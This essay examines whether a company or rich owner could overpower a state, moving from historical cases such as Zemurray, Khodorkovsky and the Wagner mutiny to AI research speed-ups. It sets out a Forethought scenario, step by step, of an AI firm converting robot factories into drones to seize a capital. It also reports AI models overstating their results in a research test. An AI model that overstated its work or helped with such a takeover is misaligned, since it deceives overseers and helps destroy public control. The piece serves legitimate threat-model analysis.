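### A businessman overthrows a government

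Sam Zemurray, who shipped bananas from Honduras to the United States, came closer than the East India Company to what people fear from a super-individual. In 1910 the Honduran government was negotiating a loan that threatened the tax breaks his business relied on. He bought a former US Navy ship and weapons to equip Manuel Bonilla, an exiled ex-president, and a band of mercenaries. They sailed from the New Orleans area and captured the port of La Ceiba in January 1911. The sitting president soon gave up office in US-mediated talks, Bonilla won the election that followed, and Zemurray got generous concessions.

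Zemurray, a rich man with a tiny force, replaced the government of Honduras within months. But Honduras was poor and deep in debt, Bonilla had supporters there, and the United States chose not to reverse the result. Zemurray also didn't try to govern the country himself.

A larger state can reverse a private takeover of a small country when it wants to. In 1995, the French mercenary Bob Denard landed in the Comoros, a small island country in the Indian Ocean, with about 30 men and captured its president. French troops arrived within a week and took Denard prisoner.

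### States that subdued their richest citizens

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled about 90 per cent of American oil refining at its height. In 1892 the Supreme Court of Ohio ruled against the trust that held the group together. Its owners eventually evaded the ruling by regrouping under a holding company in New Jersey, which had friendlier laws. Moving to another state did not protect them from the federal government, which sued in 1906. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, which split into 34 companies. Rockefeller lost control of the industry but became richer, because he kept his shares in the new companies and they rose in value.

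Boris Berezovsky and other Russian tycoons began from a much stronger political position. In the mid-1990s a handful of bankers lent money to a nearly bankrupt Russian state and ended up with some of its best oil and metals companies. They then paid for much of Boris Yeltsin's 1996 re-election campaign, and Berezovsky later held a senior post in the Kremlin. They were able to capture the state because it could barely pay its soldiers.

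Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and quickly ended the oligarchs' political influence. Police jailed Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned a television channel critical of the government, for a few days. He then agreed to sell his media company and left the country. Boris Berezovsky fled the same year. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the richest man in Russia and head of the oil company Yukos, kept funding opposition parties. In October 2003 armed agents boarded his jet at a Siberian airport and arrested him. He spent ten years in prison, while the state sent Yukos enormous tax bills and a state-owned rival took over most of its assets.

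China acted even faster against Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba. On 24 October 2020 Ma criticised the country's financial regulators in a public speech. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale yet. Regulators stopped it ten days after the speech, two days before trading was due to start. Ma then disappeared from public view for about three months. In 2021 Alibaba paid a fine of $2.8 billion, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, cutting his share of the votes from more than half to about 6 per cent.

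None of these men had an armed force or tried to raise one. Their power consisted of shares, licences and bank accounts, all of which depend on courts and officials continuing to recognise them. Khodorkovsky's fortune of about $15 billion did not prevent a few armed men from arresting him at an airport.

The columnist Jagannathan (2026), however, concludes in *Techno-feudal giants worldwide have upended the state-corporation balance* that corporate power may now equal or exceed that of the state. He points out that the United States has carried out only two major break-ups, of Standard Oil in 1911 and the telephone company AT&T in 1984, and that Microsoft avoided one after 2000. Even China, he notes, did not let Alibaba wither, because it wants strong technology firms. His examples show that governments are reluctant to damage companies they need, but not that a government would be unable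 to act if a company threatened its survival. The speed of Ma's fall suggests that it could.

### The Wagner mutiny

Yevgeny Prigozhin had an army, the Wagner group, which fought for Russia in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Putin later said that the state had paid Wagner about $1 billion in the year to May 2023. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all such groups to sign contracts with it, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence.

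On 24 June 2023 Wagner troops occupied the Russian army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, almost without a fight, and sent a column towards Moscow. They shot down several Russian military aircraft on the way. Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men, though outside estimates were much lower. He turned the column back that evening under a deal arranged by the president of Belarus. By his account it was then about 200 kilometres from Moscow. He died in a plane crash two months later, and the defence ministry took over Wagner's heavy weapons.

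For about a day, Wagner, a private army, moved through nuclear-armed Russia and met little resistance. The mutiny showed that a strong state may not automatically defend itself. But no large army unit joined Prigozhin, and one of the generals friendliest to him recorded a video telling Wagner's men to go home. Wagner also depended on ammunition and pay from the ministry it was fighting. It is uncertain why Prigozhin stopped, and he denied that he had wanted to overthrow Putin. If he had gone on, he would have entered Moscow, a city of 13 million people, with a few thousand men and no sign that anyone in power was changing sides.

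### How coups succeed

Most people who seize a government by force already work for it. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. They included only attempts by the armed forces or other elites within the state, so their count is not evidence that outsiders fail. Attempts by business leaders acting without soldiers are so rare that no comparable statistics exist.

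Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) offers an explanation of why insiders have the advantage, which Tom Davidson of Forethought summarises in episode 46 of the AXRP podcast. Soldiers do not want to kill their colleagues and want to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. A government that everyone dislikes can survive as long as each officer expects the rest to obey it. If officers come to expect that a coup will succeed, they go along with it, which makes it succeed.

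Plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already won. They seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. They occupy famous buildings, and each hour without resistance makes the announcement more believable. They also commonly gather the top commanders in a room and tell them that everyone present has already agreed. If no one objects, the coup may have largely succeeded.

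In Davidson's example of a coup, a tenth of an army might defeat the rest if most soldiers support the old government but don't know that their colleagues do too. Asking them is dangerous once a new ruler appears to be in charge. Singh found that coups led by generals succeed much more often than those led by junior officers, because a general's claim to speak for the army is easier to believe.

A company leader has almost none of these advantages. He can't order a battalion into the capital or call the chiefs of staff to a meeting. If he announced on television that the army supported him, its commanders could deny it within minutes. Owning a social network or a satellite system might help him spread the claim, but soldiers have their own communications and would wait for evidence that units had changed sides. He would need allies among the generals, a force of his own, or control of machines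 the army relied on.

The company leader could also support a president who wanted to stay in power illegally. Davidson thinks mature democracies are much more vulnerable to "executive coups", in which an elected leader gradually removes the courts and other checks, than to military coups. Venezuela is his main example. The company leader would be an accomplice, and the president could later get rid of him, as Putin got rid of Berezovsky, who had helped bring Putin to power.

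### What the winners had in common

| Contest | Distance from the company's or owner's home state | Strength of the target | Human fighters | Speed | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company v. Mughals, 1680s | Months by sea | Strong | A small force | About four years | The state |
| East India Company v. Indian states, 1756–1803 | Months by sea | Mostly weak and divided | About 260,000 by the end | 47 years | The company |
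| East India Company v. Britain, 1773–1858 | None | Strong | Never used | 85 years | The state |
| Zemurray v. Honduras, 1911 | Days by sea | Weak | A small band | Months | The businessman |
| Standard Oil v. United States | None | Strong | None | 5 years from lawsuit to ruling | The state |
| Khodorkovsky v. Russia | None | Strong again by 2003 | None | Arrest in a day, company gone in about four years | The state |
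| Ma v. China | None | Strong | None | 10 days to stop the share sale | The state |
| Wagner v. Russia | None | Strong, with its army away at the front | Thousands | About a day | The state |

In these cases, companies and rich individuals won only against weak states, and both of their military victories were abroad. The state's weakness seems to have mattered more than its distance. The East India Company lost to the Mughals when they were strong but later beat their weak successors, although India was just as far from London both times. Russia's bankers captured their own weak state in the 1990s.

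A state can also weaken quickly. The Mughal Empire still stretched from Kabul to Madras in 1739, but within a generation its emperor had signed away his taxes. An AI owner might therefore wait for a war or a constitutional crisis, or try to cause one.

### Would AI change the pattern?

Obedient machines might remove the obstacles in these cases that came from relying on human fighters. The Company's worst crisis came when its own soldiers rebelled. Directors in London could not supervise the people who fought and traded in their name. The cost of armies also ruined several company-states. Mukunda suggests, based on the use of drones in Ukraine, that an AI company might not need as many human soldiers.

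Machines would also change the guessing game that Singh describes in coups, because robots that followed their owner's orders would not choose sides by guessing which one others expected to win. Davidson argues that a plotter might need secret control of only 10 per cent of an army's machines, if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis. He also points to Ghana, where a military government had to hand back power because the rest of society stopped cooperating. A ruler who could replace those people with AI would not need their cooperation to stay in power.

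AI could also make a private attack much faster. The British government could take 85 years to deal with the East India Company because the Company posed no sudden threat to London. Some researchers expect AI to help one company act before its opponents can unite. Private conquest has sometimes been quick even without AI. Phillips and Sharman cite the historian Henry Kamen, who found that Spain used small groups of adventurers, and no royal army, to conquer the Americas. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, about two years after landing. He had better weapons, but he also had many local allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders. His victory still shows that a powerful state does not always have decades to respond.

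These changes would weaken the historical case for confidence in states. The Wagner mutiny and the coup statistics are the least useful guides to a future with machine soldiers, because their outcomes depended on what human soldiers expected and would agree to do. The defeats of Standard Oil, Khodorkovsky and Ma are more useful, because none of them had fighters when states moved against them through courts, police and regulators. A state could arrest an AI owner who planned a robot army as easily as Russia arrested Khodorkovsky, until there were enough robots to prevent it.

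Governments can also act quickly. China took ten days to stop Ant's share sale, and a state with good AI of its own might notice a threat sooner. History would be a poor guide mainly if an owner could build decisive force before the government understood what was happening, or if the government had already handed its weapons and police systems to machines the owner controlled.

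## Could one AI company pull far ahead of everyone else?

The owner of an AI company could build decisive force before a government reacted only if the company's AI were far better than anything the government or other companies had. No company is known to have had such a lead. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that a company could soon have one.

Cotra, an AI researcher, expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need it, because AI finds security holes faster than humans can patch them. Auditors may need it next to catch automated fraud, and police may need it against drones that can hunt down individuals. As long as several companies sell equally good AI, a customer who distrusts one of them can buy protection from another.

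That choice could disappear if AI greatly speeds up AI research. When Cotra wrote in June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years. She thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human AI researchers would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. The gap might even become so large that no rival AI or human institution could defend against the leader's AI, and people might have to rely on that same AI, such as Claude, to protect them from it.

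If one company pulled far ahead, the army and the police would depend on it alone for advanced AI. The company could sell them AI that really obeyed its chief executive, or it could keep the AI to itself and have it design weapons. Cotra calls the second possibility plausible and says both depend on how sharply progress accelerates.

### How three months could become years

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival when its AI makes research go ten times as fast as before. By the time the rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. That is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 and its GPT-6.2 Astra of November 2026. If the rival then speeds up tenfold as well, the gap stays at 30 months of progress. The rival will need three months to reach the leader's current position, and in that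 time the leader will make another 30 months of progress.

The gap grows further if the leader's research keeps getting faster, but it shrinks if rivals also speed up early, for instance by using the leader's own products. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, raises the possibility that most of Google DeepMind's staff use Anthropic's models under a deal for compute. A company that sells its best AI may therefore help its competitors catch up. Cotra's proposal to make companies sell any model they use internally would probably have the same effect.

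Ideas also spread from leading companies to their rivals. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation, and copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proved. They also pick up ideas from blog posts and San Francisco house parties. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. A company that kept its best model secret would cut off part of it, so secrecy could widen a lead even if research did not speed up.

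A rival could close the gap faster by stealing the leader's model. A trained model is a set of files, so a rival that copied them would have the leader's AI at once, though it would still need chips to run it. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Finally, compute can run short. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and ten times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips cannot run ten times as many experiments of the same size. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, so its model rules out runaway AI progress through better software alone. But that result depends on the assumption, and AI that chose its experiments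 better might make more progress with the same chips.

The table works through some of these cases for a lead that starts at three months.

| Case | Calculation, in months | Gap at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Research does not speed up | 3 × 1 | 3 months |
| The leader speeds up by a fifth | 3 × 1.2 | 3.6 months |
| The leader speeds up tenfold | 3 × 10 | 30 months |
| The leader goes from tenfold to twentyfold after three months, and the rival does the same three months later | By month 6: (30 + 60) − 30 | 60 months |
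| The leader speeds up tenfold, but the rival uses bought or leaked methods to catch up at four times the old pace | (3 ÷ 4) × 10 | 7.5 months |
| Both speed up tenfold for a year, then return to the old pace | By month 15: (120 + 3) − 120 | 3 months |

If both companies reach the same limit after a year, the leader is 30 months ahead only from month 3 to month 12. It would have to turn its advantage into something lasting, such as weapons or control of government systems, within those nine months or soon after.

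### How much AI speeds up AI research so far

Nobody has published a measurement close to a tenfold speed-up. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work at AI companies 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the work, which also needs compute for experiments, and because better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress, while the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. If algorithms account for 70 per cent and the rest stays at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve about 14 times as fast to make overall progress ten times as fast.

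AI models have done badly in direct tests of their ability to do research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. Harry and Anthony, who write an AI newsletter, describe a similar test by Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute, in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The engineering was flawless, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. One agent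 stopped exploring after five of its 36 hours.

These tests show that the models were weak at choosing what to try, which matters more for an intelligence explosion than writing code does. But the tests' budgets were tiny compared with an AI company's, and the companies now have stronger models. Abilities of this kind have also improved quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI reproduced about 20 per cent of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later.

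Overall progress has sped up too, though mostly for other reasons. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capability has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. That change roughly coincided with the spread of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at problems. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast. Anthropic may instead have caught up after falling behind, or used far more compute than usual.

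In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. OpenAI's own figures showed a steep acceleration in 2026, which the company attributed mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that this could change suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. After it upgraded one model, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another. Pachocki thinks AI research could see a similar surge of results as soon as 2027. If he is right, a speed-up of 1.2 is a poor guide even to the next year or two.

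It also matters whether progress comes mainly from better methods or from more chips, because a company can keep a method secret but can't hide a large data centre. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, fewer than outsiders had assumed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. Progress that comes from better methods makes a sudden lead more likely, but also harder to keep once the method gets out. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps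 the most important resource for AI research.

### The dispute over "the only private company"

The idea of a single dominant AI company became a public dispute in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker discussed it on the *All-In* podcast. He said several people he trusted had told him that Dario Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Baker saw the remark as evidence of a vision in which only Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use very powerful AI.

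The quotation is hearsay, and Anthropic denies it. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, replied on 14 August that the claim was "completely false", and the company's head of communications called it nonsense. Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight and added that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it because it fitted Amodei's public statements.

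Amodei posted his own answer on 15 August, but David Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts, pointed out that it did not directly address the remark. Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate power whatever regulators do, because models improve with more compute. He thought that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, would help only a little, since they shift power towards whoever has the most chips. But he said this was very different from predicting that only one or a few companies would exist. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI.

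*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, used the quarrel to set out a general model in which an actor reaches "escape velocity" if its power becomes self-sustaining before the actors it threatens can notice the danger, coordinate and respond. Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all did well at first because they moved faster than their opponents could unite. When their expansion slowed, even the United States and the Soviet Union had time to become allies. The essay concludes that a change spread over ten years is much less likely to leave one actor dominant than the same change over a short period.

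The model is most useful for separating the three delays. Noticing may be the hardest part, because an army crossing a border is much easier to see than a better AI model in a company's own data centre. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three models it had not released, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above its best public model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to tell them. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November, so the chart does not show that either company is far ahead of the other.

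Even published figures can fail to show a jump in capability. Pachocki proposed that companies track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. But Kaplan's figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show almost the same loss for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, about 0.904, although o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index and GPT-4o only 127.

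Some evidence suggests that threatened actors can coordinate. In July 2026 Google and OpenAI joined dozens of others in signing a letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The LessWrong essay treats the letter as the first coalition against Anthropic, but signing a letter takes little effort, and the signatories had commercial reasons of their own. A better example came in early December, after advances in breaking encryption. US security agencies issued a joint warning, and eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to new encryption methods, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Rivals and the government reacted together in that case, but no one was trying to hide the danger from them.

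A government could respond faster than the essay's wartime examples suggest, at least to a company in its own country. The US government, for example, would not need an alliance to act against a company in California. But a reader of the essay pointed out that AI could also give the company a new advantage in coordination. Large organisations have usually slowed down as they grew, because people find it hard to coordinate. Copies of the same AI could probably work together much better than humans, or than AI systems from different companies, so a company that relied on them might keep growing without slowing down.

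### How close the rivals are

By public measures, no company had a decisive lead in late 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives October scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 58 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 53 each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* (Dima, 2026), Amodei wrote in November that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart and that Chinese developers are six to 12 months behind Anthropic.

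The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how long a capability stays with a few companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

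Other estimates of the gap are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten on private tests. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Cybersecurity matters more to a state than an average score does, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts the gap there at six to seven months.

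All these figures compare released models, and Raschka notes that the leading developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The amount of progress made in a month also varies. Mowshowitz judged in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot's previous model was probably about six months behind, a smaller gap than before, but that "the months are denser now". This is a mild form of the effect Cotra describes.

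Anthropic's behaviour doesn't suggest that it expects a winner-takes-all race to begin imminently. On 30 November it announced that it would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards, although smaller-scale research continues. If it leads by three months, it is giving up as much as half of its lead. If progress were ten times faster, a six-week delay would be equivalent to more than a year at the current pace.

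### Would a lead last?

The economist Noah Smith thought in December 2025 that AI might become a vital business with low profits, like airlines. He was less sure by April 2026, when he argued in *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* that Anthropic and OpenAI had found a lasting source of demand in cybersecurity. If attackers use a very strong model, defenders need one at least as good, so neither side can settle for a cheaper one. Smith expected the same in share trading, lawsuits, fraud prevention and advertising. In the extreme case, a few people could hold most of the purchasing power in the economy, and perhaps all the power in the world.

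Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue the opposite in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two, as with many railways. AI resembles one because training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap, but training costs are small compared with the market. By their figures, GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025.

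Training costs also fall quickly for whoever comes second. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months, which cuts it to about a third in a year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), found a faster fall, to about a sixth in a year. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. About 21 months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure left out its research costs. Goldstein and Salib reply that the published figure for GPT-4 leaves out OpenAI's research costs too, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's result.

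They also doubt that a large user base will entrench the leader the way Facebook's did, because reinforcement learning relies more on well-designed practice problems than on users' data. This point is less certain, since *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage by training directly on users' feedback.

Smith and his opponents are partly describing different markets. A six-month-old model is good enough to summarise a report, so competition will keep that kind of work cheap, but the same model may be useless against an opponent with the newest one. Still, the October scores count against Smith's picture of two giants, since Google and Moonshot were level with or ahead of OpenAI. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) goes further and calls the best models basically commodities.

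However, Goldstein and Salib's argument is about prices, and even a brief lead could be dangerous. If rivals need six months to catch up, customers overpay for six months, which is tolerable. But if AI progress sped up tenfold, the same six months would put the leader five years ahead. AI companies can also be powerful in a competitive market. Goldstein and Salib sketch a scenario for 2045 in which four of them take in $10 trillion a year each and automate about 6 per cent of the world economy. They describe these companies as immensely powerful, even though their profit margins are only 1 per cent.

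### People and groups without a leading AI company

Most billionaires, and every armed group, would have to get strong AI from someone else. Buying access is easiest, but the seller can monitor what customers do and close their accounts. The developer of a downloaded model can't monitor its use or take it back, but the user needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, roughly the memory of one server with eight top-end chips. A militia could run a few copies and a billionaire could run thousands, but a large state could run more than either.

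Any billionaire could also afford to try training a model. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million on chips that do 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that such modest runs could go undetected under many proposed international agreements, which rely on monitoring large computing clusters. But that price covers only the final run, and the buyer would also need Anthropic's methods and the researchers and experiments that produced them. Without those, the same money would buy a considerably worse model.

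Downloaded models can already do serious harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, worked backwards from security fixes for the Firefox web browser to build working attacks on six versions of it, at roughly $1,000 each. Such fixes are public for a while before users receive the update.

Defenders can download the same models, and they often get better ones first. Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model in the spring of 2026 so that defenders could use it to find security flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. A gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity gives defenders that long to fix such flaws. This helps little where they are slow, as the Firefox test shows, and an attacker needs to find only one unfixed flaw.

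Strong AI gives outsiders more ability to do damage and perhaps to avoid the police, but little chance of ruling anyone. If research sped up tenfold, a group that relied on models three to seven months old would be behind the leader by two and a half to six years of progress at today's pace. A rich person who wanted to overpower a state would do better to control a leading AI company, as Musk already controls xAI.

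Attacks by outsiders could still help the companies' owners. A government that fears such attacks has a reason to buy the best defence available and to let it run deep inside its own systems. If only one company can supply that defence, the government will depend on that company's owner for protection.

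## Could an AI company build an armed force of its own?

A company that wanted a private army today would have to recruit thousands of people and arm them over several years, and someone would report the effort long before the army could threaten a national military. Forethought accepts this in its study of AI-enabled coups, but argues that AI could replace the recruits and cut the years to months. In all the study's other routes to a coup with military AI, a plotter takes control of autonomous weapons that the state has already deployed. A company that built its own force would not have to wait for the state to deploy them.

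### The scenario step by step

Forethought's researchers illustrate the idea with an invented company. The story has six steps, and each depends on assumptions of its own.

1. The company automates AI research, and progress accelerates. Its AI must be able to choose good experiments as well as run them, and rivals must stay behind long enough for the lead to be useful.
2. AI takes over the company's other office work and then its physical work, until no human employees remain. This requires robots that can do almost any manual job, and AI that takes orders from the chief executive alone.
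3. The company takes in trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. Investors, suppliers and planning officials must cooperate throughout.
4. The government tries to break the company up as a monopoly. It must have waited until the factories were running, and it must start with legal action instead of sending police to the data centres.
5. The chief executive orders the robots to make small drones and uses them against key military and government officials. The factories must switch over before the government can react, and the drones must get past its defences.
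6. He declares himself acting head of state while drones patrol the capital. The armed forces and the rest of the country must either accept this or fail to organise against him.

The company makes no weapons until the government tries to break it up. Forethought's researchers find it less plausible that a chief executive would secretly build weapons from the start, which they think would be riskier. Before the break-up attempt, most of what the company does could be lawful. US law allows a monopoly if the firm has not behaved anti-competitively, antitrust cases often last for years, and legislatures are slow to pass new laws. The company could also hide its size behind subsidiaries and firms that its allies own. It could not hide the factories themselves, so it would mostly have to keep their purpose secret.

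### Why it might work

The main advantage of using AI instead of people is secrecy. Forethought estimates that one company's AI could do more intellectual work on military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, with no employee present who could report it.

The company could also keep its industry civilian until the last moment, because a plant that makes motors, batteries and electronics for robots already makes much of what a military machine needs. Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution helped it conquer territory around the world. Thousands of firms owned that industry and individual workers ran the machines, whereas one person could control an industrial base that ran on obedient AI.

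Finally, some coups have needed very few soldiers. According to Forethought, 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, and 150 soldiers removed Gabon's president in the 1960s. Other military units did not intervene.

These cases support the scenario less than they seem to. The plotters were soldiers of the state they attacked, and a company leader could not pass for one of them. If his machines attacked the state's commanders, the officers under them would have a clear enemy and a strong motive to fight. In Gabon, French troops put the president back in office within days. A small private force might take a capital by surprise, particularly if nobody with authority was left to give orders, but these cases provide little evidence about whether it could hold the city.

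### How fast could robots and factories multiply?

Extra factories are of little use today without extra workers to staff them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this limit would disappear if AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled manual work. Robots could then extract materials, make parts, and build more robots, factories and power stations. They call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. They think it would start gradually, while humans still have to help build the first capable robots, but output could then double every few years or even every few months.

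Their figures cover most of that range. A new power station or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in ten months. If automated factories could build copies of themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them did so, their number would double about every two and a half years. Robots could multiply faster if factory construction did not hold them back. A $100,000 robot working almost round the clock could do the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year. After running costs, it would earn back its price in under six months.

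In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates more carefully how fast the economy could grow if it put all its output into more capacity. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The United States can't reinvest all its output now, because it would have nobody to run the new machines. It consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and mostly uses the rest to replace worn-out equipment. With robots as the workforce, output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Binder said in an interview with Forethought that output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

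That speed applies to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects the transition to be slower, with overall production taking several years to double for the first time. Machine tools are scarce, and electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would grow much faster from its tiny base, reaching tens of millions of units within a few years. None of this starts until AI can do any job that a person can do remotely, and Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close.

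Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, expects a faster start. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that a company with superintelligent AI would probably buy car factories, or partner with them, and convert them to make robots, as governments converted factories in wartime. In the meantime it would pay millions of people to build things in special economic zones, where unskilled workers would follow AI instructions on their phones showing where each part goes. Rodriguez summarized his view as saying that a robot economy could follow within months. Kokotajlo thinks that AI would learn to control robots very quickly and that making enough of them would be "more of a bottleneck".

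His plan is fast because it uses human workers, so it is poorly suited to a secret coup. Millions of them would know what the company was building, even if they did not know why, and any of them could stop work. A plotter who needed secrecy would have to wait until robots had replaced them. Full replacement could also take longer than the growth figures suggest. Binder points out that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. The company would still have human employees throughout its factories during that growth.

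Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. The best-known sceptical estimate, by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, is that AI will add about 1 per cent to US output over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate assumes, in effect, that AI will stay at its 2023 level for ten years. The objection is fair, since AI has improved a great deal since 2023. But it has improved mostly at work done on computers, which gives less reason to expect that robots will soon run a steelworks. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will be able to do nearly all physical work. Anyone who accepts that it will, but still expects slow growth, has to explain why. The best reasons are the practical ones that Binder himself gives, such as the shortage of machine tools and power.

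### From thousands of robots to millions

MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that manufacturers were making about 10,000 humanoid robots a year in early 2025. The number isn't low for lack of money. If robots cost $30,000 each, Amazon could buy about seven million of them with its 2026 investment budget, more than 700 years of output at the 2025 rate. Better control software would increase demand, but someone would still have to build the factories to meet it.

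The table shows how long a hundredfold increase, to a million robots a year, would take at different growth rates.

| Output doubles every | Origin of the figure | Time to reach a million robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of self-reproducing factories | About 17 years |
| 1 year | Binder's fully automated economy | 6.6 years |
| 6 months | MacAskill and Moorhouse's robots that earn back their price | 3.3 years |
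| 1 month | What one company would need to outgrow the world, according to Forethought | About 7 months |

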